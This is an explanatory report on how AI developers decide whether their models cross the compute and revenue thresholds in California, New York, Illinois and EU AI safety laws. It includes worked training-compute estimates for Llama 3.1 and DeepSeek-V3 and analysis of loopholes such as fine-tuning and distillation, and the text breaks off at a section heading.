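# How developers decide that an AI model falls below a legal coverage threshold, and how that decision can be checked

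## Compute and revenue thresholds, and who decides whether a model meets them

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each passed a law that places safety duties on the developers of the most advanced AI models. Most developers fall outside these laws. Each law's duties begin above a coverage threshold, measured mainly in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The threshold is 10^26 operations in the three states and 10^25 in the EU. The states' heavier duties apply only to developers that also have annual revenue of more than $500 million.

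In all four places, the developer itself works out whether it or its model meets the thresholds. This decision is a self-determination, and a decision that the law does not cover the developer or a particular model is a negative determination. Regulators mostly have to trust negative determinations, because a developer that makes one usually doesn't have to file anything.

### What training compute measures

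A model of this kind is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer runs data through the model and changes the parameters a little at a time. This requires arithmetic, nearly all of it additions and multiplications of decimal numbers. Engineers call each of these calculations a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of them. FLOP/s measures a chip's speed in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, gives the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, 10^26 operations would keep about 10,000 such chips busy for a year, and longer in practice, since chips never run at full speed throughout a real training run.

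Training comes in stages. In pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage, the model learns to predict a very large body of data, most often text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller or more specific set of data. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task repeatedly, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

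The total depends on which stages a developer counts. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only pretraining. They wrote that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Downstream companies also fine-tune models so often that measuring the compute each time would be impractical. But all four laws count the later stages too. That now looks like the better choice, because developers use far more compute for reinforcement learning than they did in 2024.

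### Why legislators chose it, and the case against

Compute is attractive as a threshold partly because developers can estimate it before there is a model to test. According to the preamble to the EU's AI Act, developers can know early that they will cross the threshold because they reserve the chips for a large training run in advance. The European Commission therefore expects them to estimate a model's total training compute before pretraining starts (*Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

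Models trained with more compute have also tended to be more capable. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between training compute and how well a model predicts data, and models that predict better tend to perform well on more tasks. Training with more compute costs more, so a high threshold leaves out small companies.

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that compute is the best first filter for picking out the models that a regulator should hear about and a developer should examine closely. The choice of safeguards should then generally depend on evaluations of the model itself. They concede that compute is a crude proxy for a model's capabilities and an even cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm, but it is inexpensive to measure and available early. Direct tests of capability are a better guide to risk, but developers cannot run them before training, and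 the number of users is unknown until release. They add that a compute threshold is hard to game, because a developer that cuts compute will generally end up with a weaker model.

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued against compute thresholds in the same year. According to Heim and Koessler, she questions whether compute can stand in for risk and says that any such threshold may quickly become obsolete. They reply that her paper raises relevant challenges but lacks nuance about what the thresholds are for. Their reply addresses the complaint that a threshold catches harmless models, since a later evaluation can clear them, but it is less convincing for dangerous models that fall below the threshold, because the law never triggers an evaluation of those.

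Some later evidence supports Hooker. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, estimates that algorithms double in efficiency roughly every 16 months. At that pace, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in four years, an eighth as much. Heim and Koessler expected this change to be gradual, which is fair from one year to the next but less reassuring over the life of a statute. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, point out that the latest models at the time from the Chinese company DeepSeek already fell below 10^26. US government testers nevertheless found them far easier to hijack, or to persuade to ignore their safety training, than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

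Legislators expected the thresholds to change. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, and the European Commission can amend the EU threshold. The Commission's guide for developers, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, describes the 10^25 threshold as under review.

### The thresholds now in law

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025, an archived copy of the statute), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define the key terms in almost the same words. A "frontier model" is a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A "large frontier developer" is a developer of such a model that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million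 in the preceding calendar year. For the EU, the European Commission's *Article 51* gives the compute figure as it stood in July 2026, and its *Article 52* sets out the duty to notify.

| Law | Quantity | Who calculates it | Must the developer notify anyone on crossing it? | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; for most duties, also revenue over $500 million | The developer | No separate notice of coverage; it publishes a report when it releases the model | 1 January 2026 |
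| New York, RAISE Act | The same | The developer | Yes, if it meets both tests: a disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | The same | The developer | Yes, if it meets both tests: a disclosure statement, renewed at least yearly | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| European Union, AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP; no revenue test | The developer | Yes, within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that it will | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

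Under the state laws, a developer above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold must provide a short report with each release and report serious incidents, but has few other duties. The revenue test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company that earned $400 million in 2026 and $5 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028.

The EU also has a lower tier. The European Commission generally treats a model as "general-purpose" if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers of these models have documentation duties, with some exemptions for open-source releases. A developer that decides its model falls below 10^25 FLOP is therefore usually still covered by the Act.

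### What a negative determination leaves behind

A developer that accepts that a law covers it creates a written record. In California, it publishes a transparency report with each new frontier model and, if it is large, a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. Singer and Phillips-Robins explain that the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to report or makes misleading statements. New York will publish a list of the companies that have filed disclosure statements, and Illinois will require yearly outside audits. In the EU, the developer's notification must include its compute estimate, to two significant figures, and the method behind it. Regulators can compare a company's filings with its conduct, and outsiders can do the same with whatever it has published.

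A developer that decides it is not covered usually files nothing, so there is no statement for anyone to check. The disclosure duties in New York and Illinois apply only to large frontier developers, and California has no form for declaring that a company is outside the statute. The states do prohibit materially misleading statements, but the prohibition applies to frontier developers and concerns catastrophic risk. To use it against a company that denies being a frontier developer, the attorney general would first have to prove that it is one.

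Outsiders can learn little by comparing a company with those already covered, because the reports that the states require have no entry for training compute. New York's list will help slightly more. Outsiders will be able to see that a company is missing from it, but not whether the company considers its compute below the threshold, its revenue below the threshold, or its models outside New York.

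The EU's rules should result in more internal records. The European Commission expects a developer whose model is below the threshold to keep tracking the model's total training compute throughout its life and to document the assumptions behind its estimate. However, the developer does not have to notify the Commission unless the total rises to the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model it was not notified about only after learning of it some other way.

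Some negative determinations will be wrong because the developer miscalculated. Suppose a developer estimates compute by multiplying its chips' rated speed by the hours they ran, and assumes they ran at 35% of that speed when they ran at 45%. It will get 9 × 10^25 operations for a run that used about 1.16 × 10^26. The European Commission accepts estimates within a margin of 30%, so a developer can report 8 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure is 1.04 × 10^25. A developer can also apply the wrong test. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's client memo, describes New York's definition as also requiring more than $100 million in compute costs, a condition that does not appear in the amended New York text. A regulator who has the training records and the right legal text can correct such mistakes by redoing the calculation.

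Records will not settle a disagreement about what the rule means. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, considers a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. The company may exceed the threshold as soon as it begins if the original pretraining counts, but is probably far below it if only its own work does. Curl thinks California's statute seems to include the original pretraining. The company could answer that the definition of a frontier developer refers to computing power that "the person has used", and that it did not use the power spent on pretraining. Training data that a model generates raises a similar problem. The European Commission has ruled that a developer which generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. The state definitions do not mention generated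 data, so a developer in those states could leave that compute out in good faith until an agency or a court decides otherwise.

A developer can also arrange its training to keep the compute count low. Curl's example is distillation, in which a smaller "student" model is trained to imitate a larger "teacher" and can rival its abilities with far less compute. In California, a company that trained a teacher above 10^26 is a frontier developer whatever the student's total, a limit Curl does not discuss. The company could avoid this by using a teacher below the threshold or one trained by another company. In the EU, the Commission's guidelines exclude the teacher's training from the student's total, so a company that distils in order to stay below 10^25 may have every figure right. Its determination would then be wrong only in the sense that it defeats the law's purpose, and the evidence for that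 would be in planning documents.

There is a good case for letting developers make the determination themselves. They hold the records of how many chips ran, for how long and on how much data. The calculation is also routine. The European Commission calls training compute "reasonably straightforward" to estimate, and Heim and Koessler rate it as simple and cheap to measure. Someone has to make the estimate before training begins, when an outsider can examine only the developer's plans. Many of the inputs are trade secrets. And most companies that train models are so far below 10^26 operations that requiring them to prove it would mainly create unnecessary paperwork.

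Companies that rent out chips also have some of the data, since they know how many chips they supplied to a developer and for how long. Heim and Koessler count on these companies to verify compute without exposing proprietary details. A developer may also lack data it needs. Alibaba has not disclosed how much compute it used to train its open-weight model Qwen, as Curl notes, so a company that fine-tunes Qwen cannot calculate the total compute.

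The method of calculation also matters more near the threshold. At 10^24 operations the details don't affect the result, but at 9 × 10^25 the choice of which stages to include can decide it. Heim and Koessler thought the exact method mattered little because the compute in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for distinguishing one generation of models from the next, but it doesn't help classify a model that finishes just below the threshold.

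This weakens the case for letting only the developer see the result, though it doesn't mean that somebody else should do the first calculation. California's legislature seems to have recognized the problem. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a notice inviting public comment, lists what the department must consider before making its first recommendations, due by 1 January 2027. The definitions should let a company know early whether the law covers it, be simple to apply, and be "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". These aims may conflict, because the earliest answer available is the developer's own forecast of its compute, which is also the hardest for anyone else to check.

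## Calculating training compute from published figures: Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3

A developer can calculate training compute from the size of the model and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. The European Commission accepts either method. Both need only a few multiplications, so most of the difficulty is in choosing the right inputs. Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek published unusually full figures for two models released in 2024, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, so anyone can try both methods on them and compare the results.

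### Counting from the model's architecture

For a language model, the architecture method comes down to one formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is the unit of text that a language model processes, usually a word or part of a word. A model's active parameters are the ones it uses to process a given token. In a dense model, every parameter is active for every token.

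The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. When the model processes a token, it multiplies each parameter by a number from the previous layer and adds the product to a running total. This "forward pass" takes two operations per parameter and ends in a prediction. The training software then works back through the layers. At each layer, it calculates how much each parameter contributed to the prediction's error, to adjust the parameter, and how much each of the layer's inputs contributed, to continue to the layer before. These two calculations each take about two operations per parameter, so the "backward pass" adds four.

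Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI training, tested the ratio with software that logs a chip's operations. The software miscounted some operations in the backward pass. After correcting for this, Epoch concluded that the backward pass very likely took twice as many operations as the forward pass, as theory predicts.

The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with others in the same text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, also leaves it out, because it typically took less than 10% of the compute in the models analysed. Attention takes a larger share when the texts are long.

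### Counting from the chips

The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum arithmetic speed that the training run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or for earlier calculations to finish. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. They wrote as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, and their study does not represent the Commission's position. In 2022, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommended that outsiders who have to guess use 30%. The Commission's worked examples assume 50%, which gives a compute total two-thirds higher than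 30% would.

Developers usually calculate utilisation rather than measure it directly. They multiply the number of tokens the chips process per second by the number of operations the architecture requires per token, then divide by the chips' peak speed. A hardware estimate that uses the developer's own utilisation figure therefore depends on the architecture formula. Comparing it with the architecture estimate can show that the reported hours don't fit the reported number of tokens, but not that the developer used the wrong number of parameters, because that mistake would be in both estimates.

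### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens of text. The model is dense, so all the parameters count:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Meta states the same total. The chip-hours come from its model card, which Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* reproduces: 30.84 million hours on H100 chips for the 405B model. According to NVIDIA, which makes the H100, the chip's peak speed is 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers. Meta reports that in its main set-up, with 16,384 chips, each one achieved about 400 trillion, a utilisation of 41%. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so the hardware method gives:

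30.84 million × 3,600 × 400 trillion ≈ 4.4 × 10^25

This hardware estimate is about 17% higher than the architecture estimate. Part of the gap probably comes from counting time when the chips were not training. Meta counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day period and reports that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. If the 30.84 million hours include the stoppages, the hardware estimate should be reduced by up to a tenth, to about 4.0 × 10^25. The rest of the gap comes from attention, which the architecture estimate left out. Erben and colleagues added it, allowing for the roughly 5% of training that used very long texts, and got 4.06 × 10^25.

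The two corrected figures agree more closely than the precision of the inputs justifies. Meta's utilisation varied between 38% and 43% depending on the set-up, and the model card does not separate pretraining from later stages. But with any reasonable choice of inputs, Llama 3.1 405B is well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and well below the state laws' threshold of 10^26. Leaving out utilisation would give 1.1 × 10^26 and wrongly put the model above both.

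Secondary sources can give the wrong inputs. The technology site Notebookcheck reported that training the 405B model took 39.3 million chip-hours and 16.55 trillion tokens. The hours are the total for all three Llama 3.1 models. Meta had derived the token count from its scaling laws for a model of about this size, but it used fewer tokens in training. These inputs raise the hardware estimate to 5.7 × 10^25 and the architecture estimate to 4.0 × 10^25.

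### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Much of it consists of separate blocks called experts, and the model sends each token to only eight of these, plus any shared experts that process every token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion parameters in total, 37 billion of them active for each token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

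That is a third of the EU threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula gives 6.0 × 10^25, which is eighteen times as much and six times the threshold. A careless reader could easily make this mistake, because the Commission's guidelines define the parameter count in the formula as the total number of parameters. The guidelines limit the formula to "some dense large language models", which excludes DeepSeek-V3, but for mixture-of-experts models they give no equivalent formula, only the general instruction to count the operations in each pass. Erben and colleagues are clearer, and tell developers to count only active parameters.

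The hardware method is much less certain here. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million hours of pretraining on H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. If the H800 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, its peak speed depends on the format of the numbers. DeepSeek did most of the large multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which in theory let the chip work twice as fast as 16-bit numbers do, but kept attention and several other parts of the model at higher precision. The right peak speed is therefore somewhere between the 989 trillion operations per second that NVIDIA lists for 16-bit arithmetic and the 1,979 trillion it lists for 8-bit. An outsider who has only the chip-hours must also guess the utilisation.

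| Assumed utilisation | Compute at the 16-bit peak speed | Compute at the 8-bit peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.9 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| 30% | 2.8 × 10^24 | 5.7 × 10^24 |
| 40% | 3.8 × 10^24 | 7.6 × 10^24 |
| 50% | 4.7 × 10^24 | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| 60% | 5.7 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

The highest estimate is six times the lowest and exceeds the EU threshold. An engineer would find that estimate implausible. If the architecture estimate is right, each chip averaged about 343 trillion operations a second, which is 35% of the 16-bit peak but only 17% of the 8-bit peak. Still, a regulator who had only the chip-hours could not rule out that DeepSeek-V3 was covered. The regulator could determine whether it was from the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens.

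DeepSeek also reports 119,000 chip-hours for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for all the training after that. Together they add just under 5% to the pretraining hours. The published hours cover only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. The architecture estimate has a smaller omission. During training, DeepSeek attached an extra module that predicted further tokens ahead, which the finished model can run without. Multiplying by 37 billion parameters seems to leave out this module's operations.

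### Qwen models, and two estimates on either side of a threshold

More recent open models often come with only half of this information. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists Alibaba's Qwen3-8B (2025) with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 1.7 × 10^24. That is more than half of DeepSeek-V3's compute, even though Qwen3-8B has less than a quarter of the active parameters, because Alibaba trained it on more than twice as much text.

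The table in *UberWeb* doesn't list chip-hours, so it can't be used to check this result. But the calculation qualifies Curl's point that a company fine-tuning Qwen cannot work out the total. For this model, the company could estimate pretraining compute quite well, though it still wouldn't know how much compute the later stages used.

Outsiders can also reach different estimates from the same public figures. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), a paper on making the training of language models more predictable, lists Google's Gemma 3 27B at 3.3 × 10^24, where the simple formula gives 2.3 × 10^24. For Qwen2.5-32B, an earlier Alibaba model, the paper lists 1.29 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold, but the simple formula gives 3.5 × 10^24, which is below it.

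Attention probably explains the higher Qwen figure. A calculation from the dimensions of the model's layers gives almost exactly that total if every training text is assumed to be 131,072 tokens long, the most the model can handle. Developers normally train on much shorter texts until near the end, as Meta did with Llama 3.1. If Qwen was trained this way, the lower figure is much closer to the truth, and one wrong assumption about text length was enough to move the model across a legal threshold.

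### How much the details change the total

The effect of long texts is easiest to see in Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta published the dimensions of its layers. At 8,192 tokens, the length Meta used for most of pretraining, attention adds about 4% to the operations per token. At 131,072 tokens, it adds about 67%. These percentages count only comparisons between a token and earlier ones, because a model of this type uses no others. Some software also counts comparisons with later tokens, which doubles the percentages. NVIDIA's figure for Llama 3.1 405B is 2.17 × 10^16 operations for a text of 8,192 tokens. This is 9% above the result of the simple formula, which suggests that NVIDIA used the doubled count. Neither the state laws nor the Commission's guidelines specify which count to use.

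The guidelines include a test meant to warn developers when attention is too large to ignore. They say that the simple formula suits models whose number of parameters is "significantly larger" than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the text. Every modern language model passes this test easily, because a twelfth of 131,072 is about 11,000 and even a small model has hundreds of millions of parameters. The test would be more useful if it compared the width of the model's layers with a twelfth of the text length. The width is 16,384 in Llama 3.1 405B, which is not much larger than 11,000, so a developer would know to do the longer calculation.

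Recomputation can have a larger effect. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them takes a lot of memory. Developers who are short of memory delete some of these results and recalculate them when needed. Recomputing everything repeats the whole forward pass and raises the operations per parameter from six to eight, an increase of a third. Meta avoided recomputation for texts of 8,000 tokens, and DeepSeek recomputed only a few steps that take little compute. The Commission lets developers leave recomputation out of their totals. The state definitions do not mention it, so a model at 8 × 10^25 operations on the simple formula could reach 1.07 × 10^26 if a court decided that repeated operations count.

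Even frequent failures during training can make little difference to the compute estimate. After a crash, the developer restarts from the last saved copy of the model and repeats whatever the chips had done since then. The chip-hours include this repeated work, but the architecture formula does not. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that chip failures about every three hours lowered Llama 3's utilisation by only around 1%. DeepSeek reports that it never had to go back to an earlier copy.

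Erben and colleagues would exclude abandoned experiments from a model's training compute. Including them would barely change Meta's total, because its scaling-law experiments used at most 10^22 operations each, and even a hundred of the largest would have added less than 3%.

The simple formula does not fit image and audio data well. Image models often apply the same parameters to many parts of a picture, so the number of operations depends on the picture's size as well as the number of parameters. Meta trained separate components to process images and speech and then connected them to Llama 3, but the total of 3.8 × 10^25 operations covers only text. While training the image connection, Meta kept the language model's parameters fixed. A fixed parameter takes about four operations per token instead of six, because the software does not calculate how to adjust it. At that rate, every trillion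 tokens passing through the 405B model would add about 1.6 × 10^24 operations, or 4% of the text total. Erben and colleagues would add the compute of all such components if the developer combines them into one model.

Fine-tuning was also a small part of Llama 3.1's total. Erben and colleagues estimate that one round on example answers took about 3.5 × 10^23 operations, 1% of pretraining, though they had to guess how many examples Meta used at each step. Their estimate excludes the compute used to produce the examples. For many prompts, Meta had a model write between 10 and 30 answers and kept the best. Writing a token takes one forward pass, or two operations per parameter, while training on it takes six. If the answers are of similar length, writing 30 of them therefore takes about ten times as much compute as training on the one Meta kept. That is still modest compared with Llama 3.1's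 total, but the same ratio would matter a great deal for a model with a long reinforcement-learning stage.

The number format should not affect the total. The Commission counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, as do Erben and colleagues, who note that models trained with the same number of operations are almost equally capable in either format. The format matters only in the hardware method, where using the peak speed for the wrong format doubles or halves the result.

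Erben and colleagues depart from this rule for experimental models that store each parameter in a single bit and replace most multiplications with additions. They suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to as little as 0.16 for these models. To get this figure, they divided 6 by 38, the factor by which such arithmetic reduces energy use. But the laws set their thresholds in operations, and an addition is still an operation even if it uses little energy. With the lower multiplier, a training run at the states' threshold of 10^26 operations would count as 2.7 × 10^24.

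### The Joint Research Centre study on accuracy

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods across 23 estimates for models whose developers had disclosed enough to use both. The results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, and by no more than about a factor of two in earlier work they cite. They regard this as good agreement, but it means that two estimates of the same model's training compute, both made in good faith, typically differ by more than the Commission's 30% margin.

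The study found that no standard method exists for measuring training compute across different kinds of models and training. It recommends that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the average. It also recommends an official margin of error, because both methods are approximations. Details such as a chip's software settings can change how many operations it performs.

Reporting both estimates is useful because it would expose some of the mistakes above. A developer that put all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters into the architecture formula would find that its chips could not have done that much arithmetic in the reported hours, even at full speed. Averaging the estimates is harder to defend, because if one is wrong, the official figure will include part of the error. The regulator could instead find out which input caused it.

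Even the type of average can determine whether a model falls above or below the threshold. The study recommends the geometric mean in its main text and the harmonic mean in its annex. For a model with estimates of 7.2 × 10^24 and 1.44 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25, just above the EU threshold, and the harmonic mean is 9.6 × 10^24, just below it.

The study's other tolerances are also wide. It suggests that a regulator treat a more than tenfold difference between the two estimates as evidence of non-compliance. A developer could then use the wrong number format and a poor guess at utilisation without raising suspicion. The study would also let developers leave out minor techniques that together use less than 20% of the compute, unless the regulator asks about them. If nearly 20% were left out, a model that took 1.1 × 10^25 operations would be reported at about 9 × 10^24.

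If a regulator wanted only one of the estimates, Erben and colleagues would mainly choose the hardware method. It is simple, covers every kind of training that runs on the developer's own chips, and reveals less about the model's design. But it can be imprecise. DeepSeek-V3's chip-hours are consistent with anything from a fifth of the EU threshold to slightly above it, and narrowing that range requires knowing the architecture. The hardware method also cannot separate different uses of the same chips. If a law counts some techniques and exempts others, the developer has to run them on separate chips or count operations from the architecture.

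## Distillation, fine-tuning, model expansion and inference: a 2025 study of uncounted gains

A training compute figure calculated from correct inputs can still understate what a model can do, because several techniques improve a model while adding little or nothing to its training compute. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examined four of them: fine-tuning, model reuse (mainly distillation), model expansion, and extra computation when the model answers a request. For each technique, they estimated how much training compute it saves and proposed a correction to the rules.

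The researchers wrote the 2025 study when only two compute thresholds were in force, the EU's at 10^25 and one at 10^26 in a US executive order that has since been revoked. They quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who warned in 2024 that such a threshold encourages developers to optimise models to fall under it "without necessarily making those models less dangerous". Their corrections therefore change what the law counts. They caution that their estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure savings.

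### Fine-tuning

Suppose a developer has a model that took 6 × 10^25 operations to train and wants a stronger one. Training a replacement from scratch with 1.1 × 10^26 operations would cross the states' threshold of 10^26. The developer could instead fine-tune the existing model on general-purpose data with another 5 × 10^25. Each stage is below the threshold, so the resulting model would exceed it only under a rule that adds the stages together, as the EU's does.

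Like Heim and Koessler, Pistillo and Villalobos considered most fine-tuning too small and too common for regulators to track. Developers had already shared more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama on the website Hugging Face. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, in one round or in total. They estimated that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost $100 million, so fine-tuning above the 15% threshold would cost over $15 million, and the rule would not affect small organisations.

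The 15% comes from a formula, not from tests of fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos took the scaling law that DeepMind published with its 2022 model Chinchilla, which relates compute to loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They put the random variation in loss at about 1%, and so required a 2% fall before treating an improvement as real. If loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.15, the compute must grow by a factor of:

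0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is an increase of 14.4%, which they rounded up.

The formula seems to understate the compute needed. In the Chinchilla law, loss has a floor that training can't remove, and the power of 0.15 applies only to the loss above that floor. With DeepMind's published coefficients, cutting Chinchilla's total loss by 2% would take roughly three times the original compute. The law also describes training larger models on more data of the same kind, whereas fine-tuning keeps the model's size and changes the data.

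Fine-tuning results suggest that 15% is too high. Pistillo and Villalobos chart three model families from 2021 and 2022, Bloomz, Flan and Minerva, whose fine-tuning took less than 10% of the training compute. The 15% rule would exempt all three, yet fine-tuning significantly affected their abilities, particularly on narrow tasks. The paper also cites a method called UL2R that can drastically improve results with only 0.1% to 1% of the pretraining compute. So 15% may be a sensible cutoff for sparing small companies from reporting, but new abilities can appear below it. The rule would also let a model just below the threshold, at 9 × 10^25 operations, add 14%, reach 1.03 × 10^26 and remain exempt.

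Since the study, some developers have begun to fine-tune on a much larger scale. Pistillo and Villalobos give an example of a model that their rule would newly cover, which began at 1.5 × 10^25 operations. To reach 10^26, it would need another 8.5 × 10^25, more than five times its original compute. In 2026 Cursor, which makes programming software, trained a model with about the same ratio of added to original compute.

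Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, by training it further on code and then using reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor vice-president said that only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base model. Cursor's training therefore used about three times as much compute as Moonshot's. Composer 2.5 uses the same base. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* reports, from Cursor's launch graphic, that Cursor's share of the compute was about 85%, or nearly six times Moonshot's. Both models are far beyond the 15% line, and beyond the one-third line that the European Commission uses to decide when a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties. A regulator would still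 need to know how many operations were used to train Kimi K2.5 to compare either model with a compute threshold.

Composer 2 also weakens the study's premise that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. If training only makes a model more consistent at finding solutions it could already find, its average score will rise, but the share of problems it solves at least once in several attempts will not. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) shows both measures rising during reinforcement learning. The tests covered only coding, so they provide little evidence about general ability, but the training seems to have enabled the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

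### How distillation works

A language model's output is a probability for every token that could come next. In ordinary pretraining, the software compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next in the text. In distillation, it compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's. If the text reads "she poured the tea into the cup", ordinary training teaches the model only that "cup" was right. A teacher might give "cup" 70%, "mug" 20% and "river" almost nothing, so the student also learns that "mug" was a near miss. Training reduces this quantity:

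loss = −Σ p(teacher) × log p(student)

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, and it is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

This method requires access to the teacher's probabilities. A developer without that access can have the teacher write answers and fine-tune the student on the text. DeepSeek did this when it trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on the written reasoning of its model R1, as Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains. In the strict sense, distillation means training on the teacher's probabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), but people often use the word for training on its text too. Because training on text doesn't require the probabilities, a company can learn from a competitor's model as an ordinary customer.

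Developers can also use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and the teacher scores every token. The student learns to recover from its own mistakes, which a stronger teacher's text would rarely contain. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes using both methods for six of Alibaba's smaller models. Alibaba first trained them on text from larger Qwen3 models, then had them write their own answers and adjusted their probabilities to match the teacher's.

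Pistillo and Villalobos group distillation with two related techniques from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, a new model practises a task while learning from a trained model's demonstrations, and it can surpass that model. In reincarnation, a new model is started using earlier trained models, so it doesn't have to learn everything by trial and error.

### Why the teacher is missing from the student's count

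*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) gives a compute formula with separate terms for training the student, running the teacher to obtain its probabilities, and training the teacher. Suppose a developer distils a teacher with 600 billion active parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens, into a student with 80 billion active parameters, using 20 trillion tokens.

Meta's Llama 4 models are a real case on a smaller scale. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) describes Behemoth, which has 288 billion active parameters, as the teacher for two released models, Scout and Maverick. Lockwood reports in *Llama 4* that Behemoth's training data contained over 30 trillion tokens and that Maverick has 17 billion active parameters. Maverick was trained on 22 trillion tokens, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*.

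| Compute | Calculation | Invented example | Maverick, with Behemoth as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × student parameters × student tokens | 9.6 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| Running the teacher | 2 × teacher parameters × student tokens | 2.4 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Training the teacher | 6 × teacher parameters × teacher tokens | 1.08 × 10^26 | 5.2 × 10^25 |
| Total | | 1.4 × 10^26 | 6.7 × 10^25 |

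A developer that uses the standard formula for the student counts only the first row. The teacher was trained separately, so its training compute counts toward another model's total, and if another company trained it, the student's developer may not know the figure. In the invented example, the student alone is just below the EU threshold. Adding the compute used to run the teacher brings the total above that threshold, and adding the compute used to train the teacher brings it above the states' threshold too. The European Commission's rule on privately generated training data might well add the second row to the count, but not the third.

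Maverick's own training compute is far below the EU threshold, but the total is above it if all the compute used to run Behemoth is included. Including all of it may overcount, because Meta trained the two models together and Behemoth had to process any text they shared for its own training.

Distillation through text adds even less to the count. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its student models on about 4 billion tokens of text generated by R1. Generating that much text with the teacher model in the invented example would take about 5 × 10^21 operations, or 1/2,000 of the operations used in the student's own training.

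Pistillo and Villalobos warn of an "incognito" teacher, a model above the threshold that its developer never releases and uses only to produce smaller models for sale. The tactic would work only if regulators failed to check for unreleased models. In the three states, training the teacher would make the company a frontier developer even if it never released the model. Behemoth was also never released, but Meta had announced it publicly and, by Lockwood's account, abandoned it because it performed poorly.

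### How much compute distillation saves

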